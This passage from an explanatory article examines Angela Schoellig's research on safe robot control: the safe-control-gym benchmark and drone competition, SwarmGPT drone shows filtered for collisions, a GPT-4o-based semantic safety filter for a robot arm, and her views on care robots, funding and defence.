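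Without the efficiency points, H² would have finished last of the three instead of first. Its software used no machine learning. It planned a smooth path, replanned when a gate's true position became known, and slowed down when the drone fell behind. Ekuflie used predictive control without training. Only USTC used a learned component, a small neural network that estimated the error in the drone's assumed mass from its flight data.

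The competition therefore didn't settle whether control or reinforcement learning works better. None of the three leading teams flew with reinforcement learning, and they had little reason to under the rules. Some participants complained that the scoring penalised time spent learning and that the scenarios were too uniform to require learning. The organisers had also made every team use the same low-level flight controller, which limited what a learned controller could change. In a survey, participants rated the competition's relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5 and its relevance to learning at 3.1. Probably only nine people answered, since the survey's percentages are all multiples of one ninth.

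The competition was more informative about simulation. Ekuflie had the safest and fastest flights at the two hardest simulated levels but came third on the real drone. Teetaert and colleagues explain that the simulator set no firm limit on computing time, so it waited while Ekuflie's software computed its next command. A real drone keeps moving in the meantime. On hardware, the software fell back on a more cautious approach and took about 21 seconds to finish the course, compared with about 11 for H². The organisers said they would enforce time limits in future simulations. The result is also a good reason to include inference time among the tutorial's criteria.

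The finalists' flights also differed more from simulation than the organisers' early check had suggested. Over ten simulated and ten real runs, Ekuflie had the smallest typical error, at about 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and 7 centimetres vertically. H² did about as well at twice the speed, while USTC's drone fell a few seconds behind its simulated flight. Part of the extra difference probably comes from timing, because a drone that reaches the right place late counts as off course under this measure.

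### Whether the tests are too simple

One can object that cart-poles and palm-sized drones are too unlike robots in hospitals or kitchens. The systems in safe-control-gym have two to six state variables, and they don't make contact with objects or interpret camera images. In the competition, an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and households won't have one.

The choice of systems may also favour control theory. Reachability analysis is practical only up to about six state variables, and the equations of a cart-pole are in textbooks. The suite has no walking robots with many joints, where reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage.

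Schoellig and colleagues want a benchmark to be complex enough to expose the difficulties of designing a controller, but simple enough for meaningful comparison. On a cart-pole, researchers know the true equations and can change one thing at a time, so they can tell whether a controller failed because of a wrong model, noise or too little data. When a humanoid drops a cup, the cause could be its vision, grip, training data or hardware.

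According to an outside assessment, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), safe-control-gym may suit research on moving from simulation to reality better than OpenAI's Safety Gym or DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, because it has realistic disturbances and symbolic models. Safety Gym, however, has more complex robots, including a four-legged one, as well as tasks that involve pushing.

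The simple tests can expose a controller's weaknesses, but passing them doesn't show that it is ready for use. A controller that breaks constraints on a cart-pole when the pole is slightly longer is unlikely to be ready for a hospital. How much more testing a controller needs after passing depends on how predictable its workplace is. At the March briefing, Schoellig said that robots can already do a great deal, even assemble a gearbox, where people can define the task and surroundings well. If the workplace is a factory of this kind, engineers can test the robot there on the task it will do. Living rooms, she said, all look completely different, so no single test course can represent them.

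## What she says about trusting AI in robots among people

### How to keep a care robot from error

At the press briefing in March 2026, the moderator asked Schoellig how anyone can make sure that a robot in a care home or hospital does what it should. According to the transcript from Science Media Center Germany, translated here from German, she began by saying that the robot has to understand what a table is, what is going on in an unfamiliar room, and why a person might be reaching for the table. She said "we have no better methods at the moment" for this than AI that learns from data. She added that it is hard to show that such methods always work, so it is important to be able to guarantee safety or performance all the same.

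She then explained this as making sure the robot's success rates are suitably high, which is a weaker claim than a proof. A care robot that serves 40 drinks a day and succeeds 99.5% of the time still fails about once every five days, and the percentage doesn't distinguish a late drink from hot tea in someone's lap. Trials are also poor evidence about rare failures. After 300 deliveries without a mistake, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Schoellig may have meant the explanation to apply only to performance, since she mentioned both kinds of guarantee together.

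Schoellig said that some approaches can already give guarantees, though she called the research field open. Later in the briefing, Tamim Asfour, who builds humanoid robots at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, said that nobody can give guarantees for the AI models now in use. Both can be right if a safety filter outside the AI model supplies the guarantee, as in the designs from Schoellig's group.

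Her example at the briefing was a swarm of drones that fly to music under the direction of a language model. She called this safety-critical because the drones could collide or fall out of the air at any time. The group "simply wanted to show" that it can be done, she said, and much more research is needed.

### Drones that dance to a language model's plan

Schoellig has worked on drones that fly to music since at least 2010. Specialists used to put such shows together by hand. Her group presented a first version with a language model in *Swarm-GPT* (2023), and Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *SwarmGPT*, describe a later one in detail. It works as follows:

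1. A program finds the beats in a song and notes the loudness and chord at each one.
2. The language model GPT-4 uses this information to propose a choreography.
3. Software checks the proposal for errors, such as a missing drone or a movement that does not exist, and sends any error report back to GPT-4 for another attempt.
4. A safety filter turns the proposal into flight paths.

GPT-4 can write its proposal as coordinates for every drone at chosen beats, or it can choose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a wave or a spiral, and set their speed, size and timing. Users can then ask for changes in ordinary language, such as "move faster".

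The filter plans each drone's path a short time ahead. The path has to be smooth and reach the required positions on the beat, while staying within the flying area and the drone's limits on speed and thrust. Each drone must also keep out of an envelope around every neighbour. If Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between two drones in the three directions, and a, b and c set the size of the envelope, the rule is

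(Δx/a)² + (Δy/b)² + (Δz/c)² ≥ 1.

The envelope can be taller than it is wide, because a drone's rotors push air down onto any drone below. GPT-4 has no control over this rule.

Schuck and colleagues first measured how often GPT-4 produced a usable plan, with 15 attempts for each swarm size. When it wrote coordinates, it succeeded about half the time with 10 drones, less than 20% of the time with 50, and never with the largest swarms. With ready-made movements, the success rate started at about 85% and levelled off at about 65%, even for 200 drones. Error reports raised it to between 85% and 100%. A plan counted as usable if its format was correct and it never sent two drones to the same place at once, so these rates are weak evidence of safety.

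The safety filter kept the drones at least the minimum permitted distance apart, whereas some came closer without it. In performances with 20 drones, the filter shifted the paths by an average of 8.5 centimetres when GPT-4 used ready-made movements, compared with 23 centimetres when it used coordinates. The researchers simulated up to 200 drones and flew up to 20 real ones, which stayed within about 5 centimetres of their planned paths on average.

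This supports Schoellig's claim that the combination works, at least for a show. But Schuck and colleagues warn that the filter may find no solution if the plan for a large swarm is infeasible, so they computed all the paths for the real flights beforehand. If the computation fails, the organisers can change the show. No one can compute a care robot's paths in advance, because no one can predict who will walk into the room.

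The drones also had an easier problem because a motion-capture system measured where they were, and "do not collide" is a rule about distances. Many rules in a home depend on what the objects are.

### From a rule about objects to a constraint

A robot that carries a full cup over a laptop may act unsafely even if it touches nothing. Safety rules that depend on what objects are and mean are called semantic safety. Schoellig and colleagues write in the 2026 tutorial that everyday settings require such rules, and they count them among the recent extensions of learning-based control.

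Her group's main example is a robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It handles three types of rule, which concern position, caution and tilt. For example, the arm must not hold a candle under a balloon, must move slowly when carrying a cup of water near a laptop, and must keep the cup upright.

To turn these rules into commands, the system first combines 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements into a three-dimensional map and labels each object in it. The researchers then ask the language model GPT-4o about one pair of objects at a time, for example whether a cup of water is unsafe above a laptop. They repeat each question and take the majority answer.

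If the answer is yes, software stretches the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. A function g describes this surface. In its simplest form,

g = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²,

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the forbidden zone, and a, b and c give the zone's size. Inside the zone g is less than 1, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. The filter requires

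dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

which limits how fast the margin h may shrink. In one demonstration the researchers used α(h) = h² for normal movement and a quarter of that for caution.

In an example with made-up numbers, the zone extends 20 centimetres to each side of its centre, and the gripper is level with the centre and 30 centimetres from it. Then g = (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25 and h = 1.25. The filter lets the gripper approach at up to about 10 centimetres a second normally and 2.6 with caution. Both limits fall to zero at the edge of the zone.

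### What the robot arm did

Brunke and colleagues had people steer the arm by remote control in 40 runs for each version of the filter. The table shows the share of time the arm was breaking at least one constraint, for four of the eight combinations of scene and object.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
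| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The high rates without a filter probably reflect commands that steered the arm towards hazards, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would make such mistakes. The comparison between the filters is more useful, because it shows that collision avoidance was enough for the sponge but did almost nothing about the candle under the balloons.

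The semantic filter also worked with learned controllers in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small comparison, people steering the arm with the filter completed 132 transport tasks an hour and violated no constraints. Without it, they completed 120 an hour and violated a constraint 5% of the time.

### What no proof covers

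The zeros in the table mean that the arm violated none of the constraints that GPT-4o generated. If GPT-4o leaves out a rule, the arm can break that rule repeatedly and still score zero.

Brunke and colleagues separately checked the rules against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked GPT-4o for all the rules at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of the rules it gave were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, in a home that needed 100 rules, the model would find 99 and add 66 unnecessary ones. The missing rule could cause an accident, and the unnecessary ones make the robot take detours.

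The results could be worse in an unfamiliar home, because the researchers adjusted their questions until they were satisfied with the accuracy on a validation dataset. A newer language model might have a higher success rate, but that still wouldn't be a proof.

The labels can also be wrong. If the camera system recognises 95% of the dangerous objects and the language model finds 99% of the rules for those, the filter has no constraint to enforce for about 6% of the hazards. The experiments also assumed that nothing in the scene moved except what the robot was carrying. If someone pushes the laptop to the other end of the table, the forbidden zone stays where the laptop was.

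The filter constrains tilt less strictly than position, even when the map and rules are right. The researchers only penalised rotation, to keep the optimisation solvable. The arm turned much more slowly with a cup than with a sponge, but the filter does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

The paper presents what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to combine semantics and robot control "with formal safety guarantees". The arm is guaranteed to stay outside the forbidden zones if the map and rules are correct, the arm starts outside those zones, and its motors follow their commands. This is useful because engineers no longer have to worry about every possible error of the learned controller. They still have to worry about whether the AI understood the room, which Schoellig has said is hard to verify.

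### Whether language models are enough

Oliver Brock, the Berlin roboticist, was more sceptical about large language models (LLMs) at the same briefing. He said they are unusually good with language and therefore useful as an interface between people and robots. But he doubted that this ability carries over to acting in the physical world, and he expected that closing the gap would require a technology nobody has discovered yet. He placed himself in a minority opposed to the "LLM optimists".

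One of his reasons came from experiments in which his group gave language models mechanical puzzles. He said the models often repeated a move that had already failed, and some began to ramble when a puzzle was too hard. He saw no improvement in these basic limits from one model to the next. He named no models and gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to later models. His other reason was that a five-year-old can help bake biscuits without first seeing thousands of examples.

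Schoellig did not argue that language models are enough. The drone show uses one as an interface, much as Brock recommends. The robot arm also relies on one for information about what water does to a laptop. Brock's doubts matter more for the arm, although answering a question about water and laptops is easier than solving a mechanical puzzle.

Schoellig and Brock differ more clearly on what robotics should do next. Brock wants to understand how biology produces creatures that learn quickly and can do almost anything. Schoellig pointed out that most robots have one job, and that nobody would take a surgical robot home to do the housework. She wants engineers to be able to turn a task description into a working robot faster. Her goal is more modest and makes guarantees easier, since engineers can list the hazards of one task more completely than the hazards of every task in a home.

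### People around the robot

A robot among people also has to predict what they will do. *Jack the robot moves like a human* (Schmitz, 2025), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes a wheeled robot from Schoellig's group that moves through crowds. The robot estimates where people will be over the next two seconds and replans its route ten times a second. Schoellig said it also models how people will react to its movements, which other approaches typically ignore. It doesn't stop whenever someone comes towards it, because that person will probably step aside a little. If the person keeps coming, the robot changes course.

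This should make the robot less hesitant, but its predictions depend on data about how people usually behave, so they may not hold for a care-home resident with a walking frame, who may not step aside. The release gives no figures on collisions or near misses. Schoellig said that a robot on wheels "can simply stop if necessary", unlike today's unsteady humanoids.

People can also supervise robots from a distance. "Behind every robot there is an operator," Schoellig said at the briefing. Her example was Waymo's self-driving cars, which have remote operators who can step in when a car cannot decide what to do. She suggested that remote operators could also help with surgery and in households.

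A remote operator is a good safeguard when the robot can detect that it needs help. The operator is less useful when the robot mistakes a laptop for a book, because the robot doesn't detect the error and so doesn't call for help. A remote operator also usually can't react in the fraction of a second before a collision, so an automatic filter is still necessary.

### Investment, regulation and defence

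Schoellig's other public statements are mostly about Europe's position in robotics. At the briefing she called for serious investment by government and industry, more venture capital, and less of "certain bureaucratic processes". She said that robots will change society and that Europeans would like that to happen by their own standards. She called the German government's High-Tech Agenda a good start but wants long-term investment in robotics on the same scale as in AI. She had made similar points on the Bavarian radio podcast *Blaue Couch*, which MCML announced in February 2025 in *Angela Schoellig on the BR Podcast*. According to *"Blaue Couch" with Angela Schoellig*, a summary by her institute, MIRMI, she asked for faster commercialisation, closer ties between universities and industry, and more money for start-ups.

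Schoellig coordinates the Robotics Institute Germany, so she has a professional interest in such funding. She did not say at the briefing which procedures she would cut, so her remark is not evidence that she wants looser safety rules. Stefanie Speidel, who works on surgical robots in Dresden, said more specifically that Europe's safety and data protection requirements benefit patients but complicate innovation, and she asked for a framework that combines safety with speed.

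The moderator acknowledged that defence is not quite Schoellig's field. Schoellig said that drones and other autonomous technologies now shape wars, as in Ukraine, and are extremely important for a country's security. She said people should not ignore this or the possibility of humanoid robots on the battlefield, but left open whether a human shape is right for that purpose. She was describing what is happening and did not say which military uses should be legal.

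The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation describes her work more dramatically, as a search for limits on robots' decisions that would prevent them from "becoming a threat". In TUM's *Robotics and AI as the decathlon of engineering sciences* (2023), she herself describes robots as a continuation of what people have done since the Stone Age, "developing tools to perform tasks faster and better".
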